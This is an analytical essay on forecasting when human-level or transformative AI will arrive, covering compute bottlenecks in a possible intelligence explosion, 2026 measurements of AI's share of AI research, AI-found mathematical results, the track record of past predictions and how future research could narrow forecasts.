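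Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labour and computers are equally important to research, and labour increases a hundredfold while the number of computers stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, it only doubles, however much more labour is added. The fixed number of computers limits research effort in this way whenever σ is below 1. AI progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion in AI progress by themselves.

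Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper over those years relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace researchers with computation should respond by shifting its spending heavily towards chips.

Their first model, which counts raw computation, gives a σ of 2.58. If that is right, AI researchers could largely make up for scarce computers by choosing their experiments better. The second counts the experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest AI models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

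Both results come from the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The data are weakest on the point where the models disagree. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI used a third as much computation for research as for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

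In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so AI could keep speeding up experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful by the same factor, so a company can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

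How much AI can speed up its own development depends mainly on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. Scaling laws show that they sometimes predict it well, and AI might learn to extrapolate better than people do. But somebody who had tested the transformer only in small models would have seen a modest advantage and might have abandoned it.

### Before AI does all the research

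The models above begin when AI can do every research task. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model begins earlier. As he and Thomas Houlden explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, that model includes partial automation, hardware research, and growing spending on chips.

Partial automation speeds up progress before human-level AI exists, so human-level AI arrives sooner. If AI did half of the research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast. Much of the acceleration could therefore come from automating the last few tasks, and one task that is hard to automate could delay it for years. Hardware and spending also matter because the number of chips can grow, but their effect is slower because companies need years to build chip factories and data centres.

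Partial automation can also produce a temporary burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that runs two processes, of which AI can improve only one. If each process uses half of the system's computing at first, reducing one's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. An observer might see a year of rapid acceleration and wrongly conclude that an intelligence explosion had begun.

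All these models need inputs that nobody has measured well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates how steeply automated research would speed up progress. A commenter on its LessWrong page complained that half the inputs to this estimate were guesses from five employees of AI companies, and feared that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. That seems a fair warning about the models' exact dates. The models are more useful for showing which measurements would change the answer.

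### What the companies measured in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index rates work from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

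According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press account, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the ratings. The index therefore depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

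It also measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and nothing else changed, the research as a whole would go only 35% faster. Alongside Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR's November estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace is close to a doubling. But more chips and staff could also speed up progress, and an intelligence explosion requires AI to cause the speedup.

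Cunningham and colleagues tried to isolate AI's contribution. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, which adds to research effort, which in turn improves the algorithms. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that each doubling of research effort over time doubles algorithmic efficiency. Under this assumption, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computers if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least about 15%.

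Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in engineers' productivity is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later said that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. They would have had to be more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

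This is decent evidence that, on average, AI was not yet speeding up its own development enough to reach the threshold, but that could soon change. The 9% is an average over a period when AI's help was growing, so the latest models may add more per point. The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.7 instead of 1, 9% would be enough.

Chan and colleagues, who also published in September, similarly think AI's contribution has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. People inside and outside the companies therefore agree that an explosion is plausible enough to prepare for. Their agreement does not replace the missing measurements, though, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes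 mixed.

Cunningham and colleagues think that in an intelligence explosion, AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without getting much better at work where feedback is slow or unclear. Software efficiency could then rise a thousandfold while AI remained bad at running a café. Forecasters who treat the start of rapid self-improvement as the date of transformative AI are assuming that the gains will spread to other kinds of work.

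### Whether AI could find the missing idea

If AI could help find the missing ideas, the late end of many forecasts would be much earlier. At a hazard rate of 10% a year, there is a one in ten chance that finding an idea takes more than 23 years. If AI made the search five times as fast after the first four years, there would be the same chance of it taking more than about 8 years.

The best evidence that AI can have an idea that people missed comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May OpenAI (2026) announced the geometry result mentioned earlier, in which an internal model disproved this conjecture. Mathematicians then simplified and checked the argument. Senger (2026), in *An incomplete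 attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, reports that the mathematician Sawin soon found arrangements with about n^1.014 pairs. The best proven upper limit is n^(4/3), so Erdős's original question is still open.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Noga Alon calls the disproof an outstanding achievement and notes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

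OpenAI's solution was probably not due to luck, because a second system came up with much the same approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro, working without internet access, produced a 22-page draft built around the same central ideas after 15 rounds of exploration. However, the researchers who gave Gemini the problem already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they posed it.

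In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so nobody yet knows how many are correct.

These successes show that AI can find ideas when the problem is already well defined and a proof settles whether it has succeeded. But in AI research, researchers might not know what idea is missing, and they might need a very expensive training run to find out whether a proposal works.

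In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a small sample, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Still, the result suggests that in mid-2026 AI could do most of the work of research but could not reliably produce research that experts would accept.

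AI's research judgement may be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Choosing a good next step in a project is easier than seeing that the whole field needs a different approach, but it resembles coming up with ideas more than writing code does.

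Whether AI can speed up its own development also depends on what it lacks. If it lacks original insight, it may be unable to find the missing idea, and people will have to find it first. But if it needs a better form of memory, it might discover one by testing thousands of variations, as it already does when it optimises code. A forecaster who expects the missing idea to be of this second kind can reasonably predict an earlier date, provided the experiments are small enough to run thousands of times.

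## How past forecasts fared and how uncertain forecasters are now

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. This record should help us judge today's forecasts, but people often cite it without realizing how hard it is to interpret.

### Ninety-five old predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had found the predictions by searching publications from 1950 onwards.

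Armstrong turned each of the 95 predictions into a single year. He took the midpoint when someone gave a range, the 50% year when someone gave probabilities, and the median expert's year when the source was a group. When someone predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged. This made the predictions comparable but discarded any uncertainty the forecasters had expressed, so the study can't show whether their ranges were wide enough.

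The predicted dates often differed by 50 years. They also clustered, with 34 of the 95 (36%) falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that a date about 20 years off is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant for the forecaster to be proved wrong before retiring. An innocent explanation is that someone who thinks AI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year will always give a median arrival date 20 years away. That forecaster should also report the 80% interval, which runs from 3 to 67 years.

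Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of it.

Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because human-level AI had not arrived, so every prediction with an earlier date had to be wrong. Nobody can identify the predictions that are too late until human-level AI arrives.

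The study's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title as Grace's, explaining that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what his coding of the data meant. The correction leaves open whether experts do better. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still repeated the original finding.

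The sample also favours people who wanted to publish a prediction. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people known to have made public predictions before 1980. Their answers suggest that most did not expect human-level AI by 2014. They were right, unlike the people who had published early dates, but the dataset appears to count Michie's whole survey as one prediction.

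Armstrong and Sotala also had theoretical reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge well when similar problems recur and they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody forecasting human-level AI has had that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, at least on other people's projects, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Many forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in the year computers reached some level of power. This treats AI as grind, and often the forecasters had not argued that the computing power would be sufficient without new insight.

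Sceptics have sometimes done better. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly argued in a paper for RAND that AI research was running into serious difficulties. According to *AI prediction case study 2*, computer scientists had many reasons to reject his predictions but were wrong to do so. The essay recommends being less certain, rather than believing outsiders, who are usually mistaken. Dreyfus is one of five famous cases in a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Armstrong says in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the cases show that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models beat expert judgement. Five cases chosen for their fame are weak evidence for either conclusion.

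### Recent forecasts with known results

Forecasts for the next year or two give better evidence because people can score them. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on several benchmarks by June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a score of about 13%, but the best model reached about 50%.

Forecasters later did better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on AI's prominence in the public's mind. The same forecasters' median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks doesn't favour that date over later ones, because Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI later had predicted the scores about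 as well.

The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was roughly two thirds of the predicted pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 33 months away, at the end of 2027, would take about 50 months and arrive in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median had moved from about 2027 to about 2030 by late 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues. His group then moved its dates earlier during 2026, so its forecasts have shifted by several years in both directions within two years.

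Most of the other checkable errors since 2020 have been underestimates. Superforecasters expected far less spending on training runs than companies soon made, Cotra expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did, and in 2026 she again found her forecasts for software engineering too low after only two months. These errors all concern inputs and test scores, so they don't show that forecasts of human-level AI are too late by the same amount. Someone can underestimate next year's scores and still overestimate what those scores mean for real work.

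The AI Impacts surveys include forecasts of smaller milestones that we can soon check. Grace and colleagues report that the 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Since coding agents now build whole apps from a single prompt, the programming milestones are unlikely to come late.

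Forecasters' revisions are another kind of evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If anything, each year without AGI should move the median slightly later. The median instead moved about 37 years earlier in about six years, which suggests that the forecasters of 2020 were too confident that AGI was far away. But the many small revisions since then responded to a handful of surprises, such as ChatGPT and the coding agents of late 2025, so they are much weaker evidence than a long series of independent errors would be.

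### How wide forecasts are now

The table compares recent forecasts. The rows for AI researchers come from the AI Impacts surveys, and the newest figure in them is from Portfolio's press account. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters for its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The Metaculus date comes from the site's question list in July.

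| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2059 or 2060 | A few years to centuries ahead |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2027 to centuries ahead |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 2037 to some time after 2116 |
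| AI researchers | Published 2026 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Not reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | Ends after 2100 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as the panel | 2047, if before 2100 | Not reported |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | First general AI system, on the site's criteria | October 2032 | Not reported |
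| Daniel Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | 2026 | Could take over the world if misaligned; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | About 2029 to 2126 |

The medians run from 2030 to 2116, but the ranges overlap a great deal. Kokotajlo gives about a 10% chance that the event he forecasts comes after 2050, and in 2023 the AI researchers gave a 10% chance that theirs would come by 2027. Ord's essay for Forethought shows the same overlap among 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI will be able to do 99% of remote jobs. He also notes that every estimate in a collection Epoch AI published that year had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

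The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. Combining the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median would be later without that assumption. Metaculus's date of 2032 is unconditional, so the two dates are not directly comparable, and the panel's threshold is also demanding. Sarma and colleagues think that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than surveys partly because a platform needs a target narrow enough for someone to check.

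### What wording does to a median

The 2023 survey also had a gap between answers to differently worded questions, though it was smaller than the 69-year gap between tasks and occupations. The forecast date was about 2057 when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and about 2040 when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two. Using only one form of the question could have moved that date 7 years earlier or 10 years later without any change in respondents' opinions about AI.

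The surveys are more reliable about changes than about dates, because their wording has barely changed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions matched those of 2022 and 2016. Both it and the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told respondents to ignore adoption and to set aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Wording therefore can't explain why the median date for every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, or why the median date for every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. A change in who answered might explain some of the shift, since the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778, but Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

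For some questions, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what panelists would say in future, so that it could eventually score the forecasts. Its report originally presented one of these results as a plain probability. A comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes how the institute corrected the report after criticism, in which titotal seems to have played an important part. The corrected version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that the state of AI best matches the "rapid" scenario.

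An expert could answer 23% for two quite different reasons. One expert might feel certain that progress would be moderate but expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid anyway. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone would call it rapid. Anyone planning for rapid progress would want to know which the expert meant.

### Whether forecasts should be this wide

Ord thinks the correct response to lasting disagreement among experts is a forecast spread over a wide range of dates. When equally informed people disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time, but a narrow forecast requires believing that those who disagree are almost certainly wrong. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence. Ord adds that many of them already hold wide forecasts, including some who are famous for predicting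 early dates.

Amodei is an exception. In February 2025 he wrote that AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, he left at most 5% for all possible delays combined, including a missing idea or an unexpected need for computation. Erdil, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045, had access to much of the same public evidence. Amodei also knew things about Anthropic's models that outsiders did not. That knowledge might justify some extra confidence about the next model or two, but it is harder to see how it could rule out an obstacle that nobody has met yet.

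Ord's argument is convincing against very narrow forecasts, but it doesn't establish how wide a forecast should be. Kokotajlo and Ord both know that experts disagree, yet Kokotajlo's 80% interval covers more than 23 years and Ord's covers 97. The argument also applies only to disagreements about the same event. Some of the spread among experts comes from different definitions, and a forecaster who has fixed a definition should not widen the forecast to cover the others. The rest comes largely from open scientific questions, above all whether present methods are enough, because only people who think a necessary idea may be missing have much reason to expect a wait of several decades.

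In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argue that policy should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past events, a well-tested theory, or personal judgement. They argue that human extinction from AI has no good precedents and no well-tested theory to predict it, and that nobody has a track record of judging comparable events.

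Their argument is about extinction, but much of it also applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Davidson acknowledges that his comparisons with other technologies are weak, no theory connects computation to human-level ability, and nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. Forecasts of dates are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, though, because AI progress produces results that people can score every year. Those scores can discredit a model of AI progress long before human-level AI arrives.

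A poorly grounded estimate can also be good enough for some decisions. Suppose a project needs five years to pay off and becomes worthless if transformative AI comes first. If the chance of that is 10%, the project keeps 90% of its expected value, and if the chance is 35%, it keeps 65%. Someone whose next best project is worth half as much should choose the first project in both cases. But a government deciding between two expensive policies might need to know whether the chance was 10% or 35%, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much stronger in that case. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Ord's advice is similar, although he is more willing to use his own probabilities.

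Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They rate the robustness of signals as high for growth in computation and investment, medium for the continuation of scaling laws, and low for particular dates. The ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. They also point out that few independent teams build AI timeline models and nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones.

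Sarma and colleagues also give a high rating to the general shift towards earlier dates, because it appears in surveys, on forecasting platforms and in models based on computation. This seems too generous, because these sources are not independent. Forecasters on Metaculus read the surveys, survey respondents read the news, and everyone reacts to the same new systems. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make similar errors. Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Chip companies, for example, turned Moore's law into a schedule they tried to keep, and early dates for AGI may attract money that helps bring it about.

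Wiblin quotes Christiano's point that there is no longer strong evidence against an early date. That is a reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't make late dates less likely. Christiano described people as "flying blind". He also placed events near the 90th percentile of his own forecasts from 2019 and 2021, apparently meaning the fast end of what he had expected.

Losing evidence against an early date is different from gaining evidence for one. Suppose a forecaster would give a 30% chance of arrival within four years without any indicators, and discouraging indicators had lowered this to 9%. If those indicators stop being informative, the estimate should return to 30%, and it should go higher only if there is evidence for early arrival.

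Wiblin's forecast moved in roughly this way. In July he said he would be shocked if AI research became fully automated in 2026, could imagine it in 2027, and found it plausible in 2028 if current trends merely continued. He still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. One of his reasons is that AI companies are on course to use a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030. After that they could no longer expand by taking chips from phones and games, so training computation would grow more slowly.

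### What a wide forecast is good for

Ord warns politicians against using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever credible date they like. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't ignore the risk just because there is an 80% chance it won't erupt. He also argues against waiting for certainty, since people will probably learn the date only when it is too late for most preparations. He recommends hedging by putting more effort into preparing for the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared then.

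Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against this advice. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, the damage could be severe. If it comes in 2050, those who prepared early will still have useful technical staff and ways of testing AI. But money spent on preparation is unavailable for other problems, and hasty regulation could favour large companies and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. People can also justify almost any amount of spending by appealing to catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues therefore favour measures that help whatever the date, and suggest timing the rest by what governments can observe. Governments could introduce security rules after AI is shown to have dangerous abilities, and help workers after jobs are lost, as long as they had set up the systems for providing that help years before.

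They also suggest signs that should make planners stop assuming a long wait, such as AI that completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. In late 2026, the best systems had a time horizon of about one work week, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research. Neither sign had clearly appeared, but both were close enough that an agency relying on a date after 2040 should probably have had an alternative plan. Sarma and colleagues are cautious about tying automatic responses to such signs, since AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable without any dramatic change in policy.

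Slow projects can also still be worthwhile when forecasts span a wide range of dates. Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, roughly the time a new book needs to have an effect, so he values a book at about 80% of what it would otherwise be worth. He once hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because AGI might come too soon, and is now glad he wrote it. His other examples include training students and founding research fields. He estimates that if someone's best option before considering AI takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time once AI is considered.

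The discount depends heavily on whose forecast one uses. On Ord's figures, a five-year project has to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that pays off at once. On Kokotajlo's, with a median only four years away, it has to be more than twice as valuable. A project ten times better than the alternatives is worth starting on either forecast, while one that is 1.5 times better is worth starting only on Ord's. (This assumes that transformative AI would make the project useless, which is truer of a career plan than of research on AI safety.)

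Some people accept Ord's wide forecast but think most people working on AI risk should still focus on the early case. Few people work on the problem now, so each may have more influence than they would later, when more people will have joined and will know more about the AI they face. Ord's figures make AI four times as likely to come after the next five years as within them. Work aimed at the early case therefore has to be at least four times as effective if AI comes early as work aimed at the later case would be if it comes later. If the odds were even, any advantage would be enough. Nobody has measured the advantage, and it probably varies widely between kinds of work.

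Supporters of the early case add that their work would do little harm if AI came late. That is plausible for evaluating models or planning for emergencies, but less so for political campaigns that stake their credibility on a date. Ord expects many people to dismiss the *AI 2027* group if 2027 passes without incident. Critics also point out that companies can use the early case to justify building powerful AI themselves, arguing that it is coming soon and someone careful should lead. If companies race as a result, the forecast helps make AI arrive early.

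## Whether more research can narrow the forecasts

Governments can fund research on the open questions while also preparing for a range of dates. The value of that research depends partly on how much an answer would narrow the forecast, which forecasters can estimate beforehand.

### What an answer is worth

The usual measure of a forecast's spread is its variance, the square of the standard deviation. If T is the time until human-level AI arrives and A is the answer to some question, then

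Var(T) = E[Var(T | A)] + Var(E[T | A]).

E[Var(T | A)] is the average variance left after learning the answer. Var(E[T | A]) is the variance of the mean date across the possible answers, and it equals the average reduction in variance from learning the answer.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that present methods are enough to reach human-level AI. If they are enough, the forecaster expects it in 5 years, with a standard deviation of 3 years. If they are not, the forecaster expects it in 25 years, with a standard deviation of 15. The two variances, 9 and 225, average 117. Each mean is 10 years from the overall mean of 15, which adds 100, so the total variance is 217 and the standard deviation is 14.7 years. Learning whether present methods are enough would, on average, remove the added 100, or 46% of the variance.

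The two answers contribute very differently to that average. A "yes" would cut the standard deviation from 14.7 years to 3, but a "no" would leave it at 15. For a forecaster who began 90% confident that present methods are enough, a "no" would nearly double the standard deviation from its initial 8.2 years. That answer would still be useful, because it would correct a forecast that was much too early.

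Real studies seldom settle a question. If a study points to the right answer 80% of the time, the forecaster is left with odds of 80 to 20 in favor of the answer it supports, and the variance falls by only 17%.

Answering some questions would not change a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She thinks there is a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but her 3% would stay the same if it happened. Many benchmark scores don't help narrow timelines either, because people who expect transformative AI early and people who expect it late predict about the same scores.

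### Longer tasks and messier ones

A good measure can make a forecast very accurate. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) note that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. The extended line reached Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, the year a computer beat him. Human-level AI lacks the agreed rating scale and human champion that chess had. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also invited 32 experts to say what AI forecasters should study. The priorities of the 15 who took part included better measures of progress and ways to check forecasts before the predicted event.

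Longer test tasks would show whether AI's time horizon keeps growing, which would help in interpreting measured progress. METR's older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and its newer one reaches about a work week. Longer tasks are expensive to add because testers have to time people doing them. If three professionals each attempted 30 tasks that take a work month, the work would take about 15,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at $100 an hour. Tasks that take a work year would cost $18 million. AI companies could easily afford this, but timing a year-long task takes a year, and if horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold in that time.

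New tests also stop being useful quickly. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the experts' 90%. The leading models have since scored too close together for the exam to rank them well. When one answer option was hidden, GPT-4 could also guess it 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen some of the questions in training.

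Sarma and colleagues recommend tests with fresh or secret questions, and name FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, as one designed to last much longer. By September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, Epoch AI had declared FrontierMath's hardest tier saturated. OpenAI had also paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results.

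A longer test of tidy programming tasks would provide little evidence about whether AI is catching up on messy work. Wiblin points out that the two kinds of work differ so much that it is unclear what it would mean for AI to improve by 20% on one and 10% on the other.

Paired tests could get around this. Testers would prepare two versions of the same project, one with a full specification and an automatic check, and the other with missing information, clients who want different things, and human judges. They would measure both versions by the time people need to complete them. The table shows what testers would see in the meantime at the three growth rates that earlier put month-long messy tasks about 2.5, 5 and 25 years away.

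| Messy horizon doubles | Growth after one year | Growth after two years |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as the tidy one (every four months) | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| Half as fast | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| A tenth as fast | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold |

If each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the growth calculated from two of them could be wrong by a factor of 2.25. One year of testing would then be enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom row, and two years would be enough to distinguish all three. Few other studies could show so quickly whether the wait is 5 years or 25, although the result would hold only if the growth rate stayed the same.

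Finding out whether any improvement at messy work carried over from practice on checkable problems takes a transfer experiment, because paired tests cannot show this. Researchers would give several copies of a model different amounts of extra practice on code and mathematics, then test them all on messy projects. If performance on those projects rose steadily with the amount of practice, that would be good evidence that present methods can go further without a new idea. Outsiders can run this experiment on openly available models, but the results may not hold for the largest models. The transformer's advantage, for example, was modest in small models.

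Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on the sufficiency question will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. They want to know whether such models can handle problems unlike their training data, reason about cause and effect, and complete long, multi-step tasks. In early 2026 the largest runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. If budgets grew 2.5-fold a year from $1 billion, they would reach $10 billion in about two and a half years.

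Even then, the result would be hard to interpret. Developers will change their data and training methods along the way, so success would not show that scale alone was responsible. Sarma and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how to design tests that distinguish real generalisation from skilful interpolation between familiar examples.

### Trials of research speed-up

The best way to learn how much AI speeds up research is a randomized trial that compares work done with and without it. METR ran one with experienced open-source programmers in 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that AI tools made the programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about today's tools. The programmers' mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence, including the fourfold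 gain that Anthropic's engineers reported, consists of people's impressions of their own productivity.

The trial will get harder to repeat as AI improves, because programmers who depend on AI may refuse to work without it. A trial of programmers also cannot show how quickly AI itself would advance. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year of his doctorate a decade ago would now take an afternoon, but that better tools of this kind had only kept progress roughly constant. Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may do a growing share of the research only because maintaining the present pace requires it.

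To find out whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a company would have to vary the numbers of AI researchers and chips separately. It could randomly assign similar projects to four groups. One would get the usual resources, another ten times as many AI researchers, another ten times as many chips, and the last both. If extra AI researchers achieved much only when they also had extra chips, a shortage of chips would probably limit an explosion. This experiment would provide far better evidence than the 27 observations of company spending from which Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers. But it would cover only projects small enough to repeat, and the company would have to divert scarce chips from its own work.

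Only the companies can run such trials, and they already hold the most useful data, including records of who wrote which code and how many experiments AI agents ran. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record this data in a standard form and share it with regulators or a trusted group of outsiders.

Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute, because readers can easily misunderstand selected figures. For example, Anthropic found that Claude made better research decisions than its staff 64% of the time, but Wiblin points out that this covered only cases where the researchers thought they had taken a wrong turn. Where they thought they had chosen well, Claude had a better idea only 20% of the time. Also, AI judged which idea was better.

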